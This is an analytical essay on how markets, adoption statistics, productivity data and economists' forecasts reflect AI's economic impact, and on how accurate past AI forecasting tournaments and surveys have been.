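Andrews and Farboodi study changes in interest rates, which avoids the question of what their level should be. They measured how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors thought AI would affect only the profits of technology companies, these yields should hardly move.

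Bond yields fell after the releases, at some maturities by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points, and the drop lasted about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with those for 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a pattern this strong would arise by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%.

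They then split the releases by whether the median date on the Metaculus question about general AI moved earlier. The fall in yields was larger around the 17 releases where it did, and much less likely to be chance (0.7% for the shorter window and 4% for the longer one). Yields showed no significant change around the other 13.

This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predict, since they argue that good news about AI should raise interest rates. Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points across all 30 releases. The result could also mean that each release lowered the perceived yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and doubt the model's assumptions.

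They discuss several other explanations, including Maresca's. Another is that an AI boom enriches wealthy people, who save much of what they gain and bid up the price of safe bonds. A third is that faster productivity growth would improve the government's finances, making its debt safer, so investors would accept lower yields. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, because tax revenue grows with the economy much faster than spending does. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US default.

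The finding is also somewhat fragile. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. Removing two or three dates can make the result statistically insignificant, although its direction stays the same. The result may also depend on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download, and finds that yields rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median open-weight release. When open and closed models are both included, the cumulative effect is hard to distinguish from zero. However, Andrews and Farboodi report that their results are similar after adding Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open-weight models.

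The study gives moderate evidence that investors think AI could affect the whole economy. It can't show whether they expect faster growth, greater inequality or something else, so it provides no number for scoring public expectations about any of these.

### Shares and the autumn sell-off

Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares around the same releases, even though share prices seem like more direct evidence about AI. Chow and colleagues give several reasons why share prices are hard to interpret. Shares become worthless if AI kills everyone. Even if AI goes well, governments might seize the profits, or the companies might have promised to give them away. The company that succeeds might not be listed on a stock exchange. Faster growth also raises the interest rate investors use to discount future profits, which can cancel out the effect of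 higher profits on share prices.

A simple formula for a share's price shows how that last effect works:

P = D / (r − g)

D is next year's payout to shareholders, r is the return they require and g is the growth rate of payouts. If payouts grow in line with consumption and r follows the Ramsey rule, the denominator, r − g, becomes ρ + g(1/σ − 1). When σ is 1, growth has no effect on the price for a given payout. When σ is 0.5 and ρ is 1%, raising growth from 1% to 2% cuts the price by a third. So average share prices could fall because investors had become more optimistic about AI.

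Share prices can also fall because investors fear what capable AI would do. In February 2026, a widely read essay by Citrini imagined AI replacing white-collar workers so quickly that consumer spending collapsed. Some people blamed the essay for a drop in the stock market, as Halperin and his host discuss in the Mercatus Center interview.

The larger fall that autumn is harder to attribute to one belief. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), lists investors' worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction, none of which concern what AI can do.

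A modest change in financing conditions can move prices even if nobody's beliefs about AI change. If investors require a return of 8% and expect payouts to grow by 5% a year, the formula gives a price of 33 times next year's payout. If the required return rises to 8.5%, the price falls by 14%, to about 29 times. In practice the causes are mixed together, and they can't be separated using the index alone.

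Prediction markets on share prices have the same limitation, and their odds also depend on how the contract defines the event. On October 10, Polymarket put the chance of the AI bubble bursting by the end of the year at 6%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) interpreted this as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds through December". But shares can fall sharply without meeting a contract's definition of a burst bubble. Over October and November, the main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value.

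By December, the fall in share prices gave reasonable support to the October claim that AI shares were overpriced, but much less to the claim that AI itself was overhyped. After the November 5 drop, METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling faster than before, yet on December 4 the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, slightly below its level after that drop.

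## Adoption and economic figures

Share prices depend on what investors expect AI to earn. Adoption and economic statistics are less speculative because they record what people and firms have already done with AI, and people who think it is overhyped often cite them. But these statistics also conflict. In the autumn of 2026, one could truthfully report either that a quarter of American firms used AI or that more than half did.

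### Who uses AI

The official US figure for business use of AI comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks whether a business used AI in the last two weeks. The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses in six panels. Each panel reports every 12 weeks, so about 200,000 businesses get the questions in any two-week period. Each business counts equally, whether it has four employees or 40,000.

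Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, counts payments for AI instead. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that this misses free tools, AI features inside other software, and how much people use what their firm has bought. Ramp's customers may also be more interested in new software than the average firm. The consultancy McKinsey asks individuals around the world whether their organizations use AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 36% of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents work at organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

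The main source on individual adoption is the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Its latest results appear in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Figures for users worldwide come from AI companies' own publications, such as OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

| Group | Latest value | Date | What counts as use |
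|---|---|---|---|
| US firms (Census Bureau) | 25.0% | Two weeks to November 1, 2026 | AI in any business function |
| US businesses in Ramp's data | 55.9% | September 2026 | A payment for AI that month |
| Organizations worldwide (McKinsey) | Nearly 90% | May to June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function |
| US adults | 62% | May 2026 | Any use of generative AI |
| US workers | 45% | May 2026 | Any use for their job |
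| US workers | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 | Use for work in the past week |
| US work hours | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 | Hours in which workers had help from generative AI |
| OpenAI's users worldwide | 1.2 billion | September 2026 | Weekly use |

Much of the gap between firms' and workers' rates of AI use exists because larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work around the same time. If the 32% and 41% figures are both right, at least 9% of workers were using AI at firms that told the Census Bureau they did not use it.

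The wording of the question also affects the figures. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% did. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to 17%, although firms had hardly changed. In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI. The new name made almost no difference to the results. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which republishes the Census data, gives 24.6% for the last survey with the old name and 24.2% and 25.0% for the next two.

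Two surveys can disagree even when they seem to measure the same thing. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study by Gallup and two partner organizations, which found that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly. The Real-Time Population Survey's figure is 39.2%, which is 11 points higher. That gap is as large as all the growth the Real-Time Population Survey has recorded since the third quarter of 2024.

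Most of this use is shallow. Equitable Growth reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them. Use also depends on more than what the technology could do. Researchers predicted from the content of the job that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but 16.8% do, probably because they handle sensitive records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use it, about twice the predicted share. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, so inexperience may explain part of the shallowness.

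### Revenue, output and productivity

Revenue shows that customers value AI enough to pay for it, which is stronger evidence than a "yes" in a survey. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is $68 billion annualized. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

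These totals are not quite comparable. In September the press widely reported annualized revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI. Axios explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that this figure was adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Together the two companies take in about $118 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of world output. That revenue understates AI's value to the many people who use it free, but it could overstate lasting demand if firms are paying for trials they will later drop.

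In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated on November 9 that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% together with the stock market boom. Spending on data centers is far larger, but most of it goes to imports, which GDP excludes. If a company spends $100 on a data center and $70 of that buys foreign chips, the direct addition to GDP is $30. The 0.3% comes from building the data centers, so it would be the same if they stood idle. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

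Workers do report saving time. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* explains that the Real-Time Population Survey asks people who used generative AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it, and counts everyone else's savings as zero. Reported savings came to 2.2% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% in the third quarter of 2024. If people estimate their savings correctly and spend the saved time working, AI has been adding about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour.

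That would be hard to see in national statistics. US labor productivity grew by an average of about 1.9% a year in the five years to 2025, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The growth rate often changes by more than 0.3 points from one year to the next for unrelated reasons. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labor and capital can't explain, grew by about 1% a year.

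Executives have noticed even less effect from AI than workers have. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The workers and the executives may both be right about the past, because few executives would notice if AI saved 2% of their staff's hours, especially if staff spent the saved time on breaks.

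### Three studies of jobs

Research on employment seems more contradictory. Karger and colleagues summarize three studies from 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other work after generative AI spread. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI. Gimbel and colleagues found that the share of US workers at each level of exposure to AI had stayed broadly stable.

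Both American studies can be correct. Suppose young workers in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce. A 13% fall among them would cut total employment by about a quarter of one percent, too little to show up in the overall mix. A relative fall can also come mostly from growth in other jobs. If employment drops by 4% in exposed jobs and grows by 10% in others, the relative decline is about 13%.

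The Danish result is stronger evidence against blaming AI. If firms were replacing junior staff with AI, those that use it should have cut more junior jobs than those that don't. They did not, which suggests another cause, such as weaker demand for the kinds of work these young people do. AI could still be a cause, because a firm that expects to buy it next year may stop recruiting graduates now and would appear in the data as a non-user.

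The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite Davis (2026), who finds that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there have not fallen. Lower demand for workers would normally reduce wages too. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found rising wages in exposed jobs, which could mean that firms are keeping fewer but more experienced workers.

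The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over six months. In the latest round, from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Two years earlier, 2.8% had reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Those two figures add up to slightly more than the roughly 5% of firms then using AI, so either the percentages describe only AI users or such small numbers are partly noise. There is no sign of a large net effect in either case. But the survey could miss some job losses, because a firm that decided not to replace departing trainees might well answer "no change".

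The belief that AI has already caused mass unemployment is false by all of these measures. Whether AI is making it harder for graduates to get a first job in an exposed occupation is still an open question, so marking that belief right or wrong in a survey would go beyond the evidence.

### How much a lag can explain

The best public models succeed at least half the time on checkable tasks that take a person about a week, yet AI barely shows up in national statistics. There are several good reasons why neither fact should cast doubt on the other, though people often treat them as conflicting.

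An extremely capable technology can still have a small total effect while people use it for a small share of their work. Workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their hours in spring 2026. Even if it had made all those hours unnecessary, output per hour would have risen by less than 7%.

Firms also have to make other changes before they benefit from the technology. They must decide which work to hand over, who checks it and what existing staff will do instead, and they bear the costs of these changes first. When Karger and colleagues asked economists why they expected only modest growth from powerful AI, the economists most often cited such lags, comparing AI to electrification, cars and personal computers.

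The statistics also miss some of the benefit, because GDP mostly counts what people pay for. If someone uses a free chatbot to contest a parking fine, GDP doesn't change, or it falls if they would otherwise have paid a lawyer.

These arguments are sound, but people can use them to excuse any disappointing figure indefinitely. Such an argument is useful only if whoever makes it specifies a result that would count against it. It helps to separate slow adoption from delayed benefits after adoption.

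The share of work hours assisted by AI grew from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps growing by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach nearly 9% by mid-2028. If AI capabilities keep improving but the share is still below 8% by then, workers will probably have found AI less useful than its test results suggest.

If the share instead keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach 20% in early 2031. Workers currently save about a third of an hour for each hour they use AI. At that ratio, they would be saving 7% of all work hours by 2031, compared with 2.2% now, which should make output per hour grow about one percentage point a year faster than it otherwise would. This makes US labor productivity growth over the five years to mid-2031 the figure to watch. If AI assists at least 20% of work hours by then and productivity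 has still grown by no more than 2% a year, the lag will be a poor explanation, because people will have adopted the technology without the savings they report turning into output.

A deep recession could produce the same result, so this test isn't conclusive. Failing it would count against inferring economic value from the capability measurements, but it wouldn't show that the measurements were wrong.

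Electricity took decades to transform factories, so some defenders would ask for longer. Much of that delay was slow adoption, because owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit. Nearly half of American workers have taken up generative AI within four years of ChatGPT's release. If AI is spreading unusually fast, it is hard to argue that its effects need as long as electricity's did. Firms also predict their own adoption fairly well now. At the end of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper described by TechInformed.

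### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is the most detailed attempt so far to connect forecasts of AI capability with economic forecasts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed it, and just two of the economists came from the list of the most famous ones. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to correct for this.

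Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, in scenarios very similar to LEAP's. In the slow scenario, AI can again do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all the jobs that take five days, and robots can wash dishes as quickly as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and AI researchers do years of work in months or days. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, and a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human.

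On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The average for rapid progress was 12.6% among superforecasters and 18.1% among the public.

Everyone then forecast average annual US GDP growth, first based on all they believed about the future (the unconditional forecast) and then assuming a particular scenario came true (the conditional forecast). The table gives each group's median forecast, with AI company staff and policy researchers combined as "AI experts".

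| Group | 2025–29, unconditional | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, unconditional | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For 2025–29, the economists' medians were 2.0% if progress is slow and 2.6% if it is moderate. Weighting the three scenarios by their average probabilities gives

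0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

which agrees with their unconditional forecast. The economists are therefore not ignoring AI when they forecast 2.5%. They expect a good deal of progress and think that most of it will do little for growth by 2030. Their figure is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that the study compares it with.

Even in the rapid scenario, every group's median forecast is far below 30% growth, the usual threshold for an economic explosion. But small differences in growth add up. On the economists' forecasts, the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 with rapid progress than in their unconditional forecast. The economists also expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by then if progress is rapid, compared with 62% in early 2026. The study attributes roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

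The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in 2025–29 would be below 1.2% and a one-in-ten chance that it would be above 5.5%. The survey also showed respondents charts of past growth while they answered, which may have moved their forecasts closer to past rates.

### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

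Two economists can disagree about growth because they expect different AI or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. To tell these apart, Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' forecasts. One can picture the method as drawing a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, and then a growth rate from that economist's forecast. The variance of the result splits into four parts:

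Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S, F)] + E[Var(E[Y | S, F] | S)] + E[Var(m | F)] + Var(E[m | F])

Here Y is growth, S is the scenario, F is the forecaster, and m is the average growth forecast for the scenario drawn. E is an average and Var is a variance. The table lists the four parts in the same order, with labor force participation (the share of adults working or looking for work) in the last column.

| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2025–29 | GDP growth, 2045–49 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
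|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the effects of a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about those effects | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Nearly all the disagreement between economists is about what AI would do to the economy. For growth in 2025–29, that disagreement accounts for 16.1% of the variance, about 50 times as much as disagreement over how fast AI will progress.

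The ratio of 50 is probably too high. The study collected a full range of outcomes only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, so the analysis combines slow and moderate progress. But economists disagree a lot about how likely each of those two is, with the middle half giving the slow scenario anywhere from 17% to 60%. Combining them counts this disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about AI's effects. A rough calculation from the medians moves one or two percentage points from the second row to the fourth, which would still leave disagreement about effects several times as large as disagreement about progress.

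The results for 2050 are weaker evidence because the scenarios describe AI only at the end of 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may imagine very different AI in 2050, and the second row also includes that disagreement. Karger and colleagues note that people may read the same scenario differently, which would cause a similar problem even for 2030, but they found little sign of this in the written explanations.

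The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks forecasters mostly agree on how AI would affect growth and differ on whether very powerful AI will arrive. For example, the skeptic Daron Acemoglu and the more optimistic Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek use compatible theories but apply them to very different AI.

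Cunningham may be right about the debate between economists and AI companies, because some people in the industry forecast far more growth than anyone in the survey's middle range, and they may be imagining AI that goes beyond even the rapid scenario. On disagreement among economists, the study's evidence is better. Published estimates based on what AI could already do also vary widely. Acemoglu estimates that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. When LEAP's panel answered similar questions in February 2026, it thought rapid progress was more likely than this study's participants did, but its economic forecasts were hardly different.

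Much of the apparent conflict between standards for scoring the public therefore comes from comparing different quantities. METR's trend measures the length of tasks AI can complete, the Census figure measures whether firms use AI, and GDP measures everything the country produces. An economist can expect AI to do almost all week-long freelance programming jobs by 2030 and still forecast 2.5% growth. The public's median growth forecast is 2.4%, almost the same as the economists', though the public expects AI to handle eight-hour software tasks seven years later than the experts do. On this evidence, the public may underrate what AI will be able to do without underrating its effect on the economy.

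Some conflicts remain even when sources forecast the same quantity. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected people to use generative AI in 10.1% of US work hours in 2030. LEAP's public participants expected 10%, and its experts expected 18%. The share will be about 11% in mid-2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or about 17% if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

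## Whether past accuracy can choose the standard

When two guides forecast the same quantity and disagree, one way to choose between them is to check which has been more accurate. By late 2026, several sets of AI forecasts had come due, including part of a large 2022 tournament, a survey about 2025 and a few of LEAP's questions.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The tournament asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarizes the results.

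Both groups expected much less from AI than it achieved. The table shows the probability each gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
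| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each figure is the chance of progress at least that fast, a calibrated group's figures should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The chance that four independent figures would all be 20.1% or lower is about 1 in 600. For the experts, whose highest figure was 43.5%, the chance is about 1 in 28. But the four outcomes are far from independent, because better language models raised all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four.

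The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. Their greater accuracy on AI may show that they understood it better, or only that experts tend to expect a lot of progress in the technology they work on.

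Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. That is a good reason to generally take forecasters more seriously than the public, but it doesn't show how far behind the public was on AI, because the score covers all subjects together.

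### Why "no change" is hard to beat

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that move slowly.

Suppose, for example, that a tournament has 38 questions, of which 34 ask about events that do not happen and four ask about AI milestones that do. The "no change" rule gives all 38 events a probability of 0%. Two people each give the 34 events 20%. For the AI milestones, one gives 10% and the other 25%, roughly the average forecasts of the XPT's superforecasters and experts, respectively.

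| Forecaster | Brier score, 34 other events | Brier score, 4 AI milestones | Brier score, all 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No change" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.105 |
| Person who gives AI 10% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.121 |
| Person who gives AI 25% | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.095 |

The "no change" rule gets the worst possible score on AI but still beats the first person overall, because she gets a small penalty on each of the 34 events she thought might happen. If eight of the 38 questions had been about AI, she would have narrowly beaten the rule. The winner depends on the mix of questions, so a rule's overall rank is a poor guide to how it will do on AI.

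Extending the trend is less vulnerable to this problem, because it predicts little change where little has changed and fast growth where growth has been fast. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that this median beat a forecast of "no change", but none that it beat the trend. A median cancels out errors that differ from person to person, so it can't help much when nearly everyone errs in the same direction, as they did on AI.

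Still, someone has to choose which trend to extend. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether AI's faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends. The faster pace continued, and he underestimated progress. Some benchmarks are also too new to have a trend. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, was less than two months old when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from about 2% to about 24%.

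### Earlier benchmark forecasts

Superforecasters also underestimated AI in a contest that began before the XPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes this contest, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still expected too little progress.

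Metaculus's record looks different when the questions go beyond benchmarks. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament of 111 questions there, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, finds no bias when he pools those questions. But the crowd underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. These errors canceled out, so a researcher who looked only at the pooled result would have thought the crowd a fair standard for every kind of question.

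Prieto has doubts about the conclusion that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. The computing questions were partly about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

The crowd was not very accurate either. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which is zero for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the possible range and higher for one that puts more on the true value. The crowd averaged 0.70 in this tournament, despite the prize money, compared with 2.17 across all of Metaculus's questions about quantities. When it was too optimistic, it was usually by a wide margin.

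Forecasters with a good record can also go wrong later. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews an early survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, and judges that after six years their forecasts looked "just right" on the whole. Someone who trusted AI researchers for that reason would have been badly misled by their later median forecast of 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem.

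### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 who answered were mostly fairly new to AI work, and half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Value first shown to forecasters | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
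|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
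| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with two almost exact and only Cybench off by 20 points. Some people had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they would suggest that the companies' models were dangerous. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the $4.7 billion figure shown to forecasters was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19 billion.

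Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, so forecasters were neither very overconfident nor very underconfident. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

Three more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The medians' Brier score was therefore 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three decisions by one company are a weak test of skill.

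The winners' records are no easier to interpret. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic on benchmarks and "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting $17 billion. She notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her time-horizon forecast for the year already looked too low. Lowering her 2026 benchmark forecasts to correct for her earlier optimism would therefore have moved them in the wrong direction.

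Rankings also depend on when people forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall but eighth among the 138 people who forecast before OpenAI announced o3, according to the AI Futures Project. People who answered a few weeks later knew that o3 had just raised several of the scores. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so some later forecasters overreacted.

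AI 2027, which Kokotajlo wrote with Eli Lifland and others, erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario expects in a year takes about 18 months. By July 2026, with more data, they put the figure closer to 75%. The grade also depends on the method. Taking the median of all the individual predictions, instead of first grouping them by category, gives 84%. One of the scenario's largest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. But OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's forecast.

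### LEAP's first results

In October 2026, Todd, who had joined LEAP's panel in August 2025, compared some of the panel's forecasts with what had happened. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, which was also well above average. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

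AI Digest's readers predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, about eight months before Todd answered a question with a later deadline. The readers volunteered through a newsletter and had no proven record as a group, while LEAP's panel includes leading scientists and superforecasters. On this benchmark, following AI closely seems to have mattered more than credentials.

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. He also writes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

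One of the apparent underestimates is less clear. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the institute had told them the current figure was 2%, which it later revised to 4.1%. They had predicted that the figure would double, and on the revised data it grew by about 40%, so they underestimated the level but overestimated the growth. Scoring this forecast mainly penalizes people for trusting the number they were given.

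Grading forecasts before their deadline also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. If AI reaches a score of 50% in June, a forecast of 30% by December is already too low, but a forecast of 90% can't be shown to be too high until December. Todd thinks his own median forecast of $225 billion for revenue at leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. It probably will, since OpenAI and Anthropic are together at about $118 billion.

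Even so, early grading seems unlikely to explain all the underestimates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because top forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. He writes that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI seems to have solved one in September. Some experts deny that this is an anomaly. This miss alone is weak evidence, because one in twenty events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance will happen. It is stronger evidence when combined with similar earlier misses in the Steinhardt contests and the XPT.

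Alexander includes AI forecasting systems in this criticism. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on general questions. Neither the systems nor the superforecasters built that record on questions about AI.

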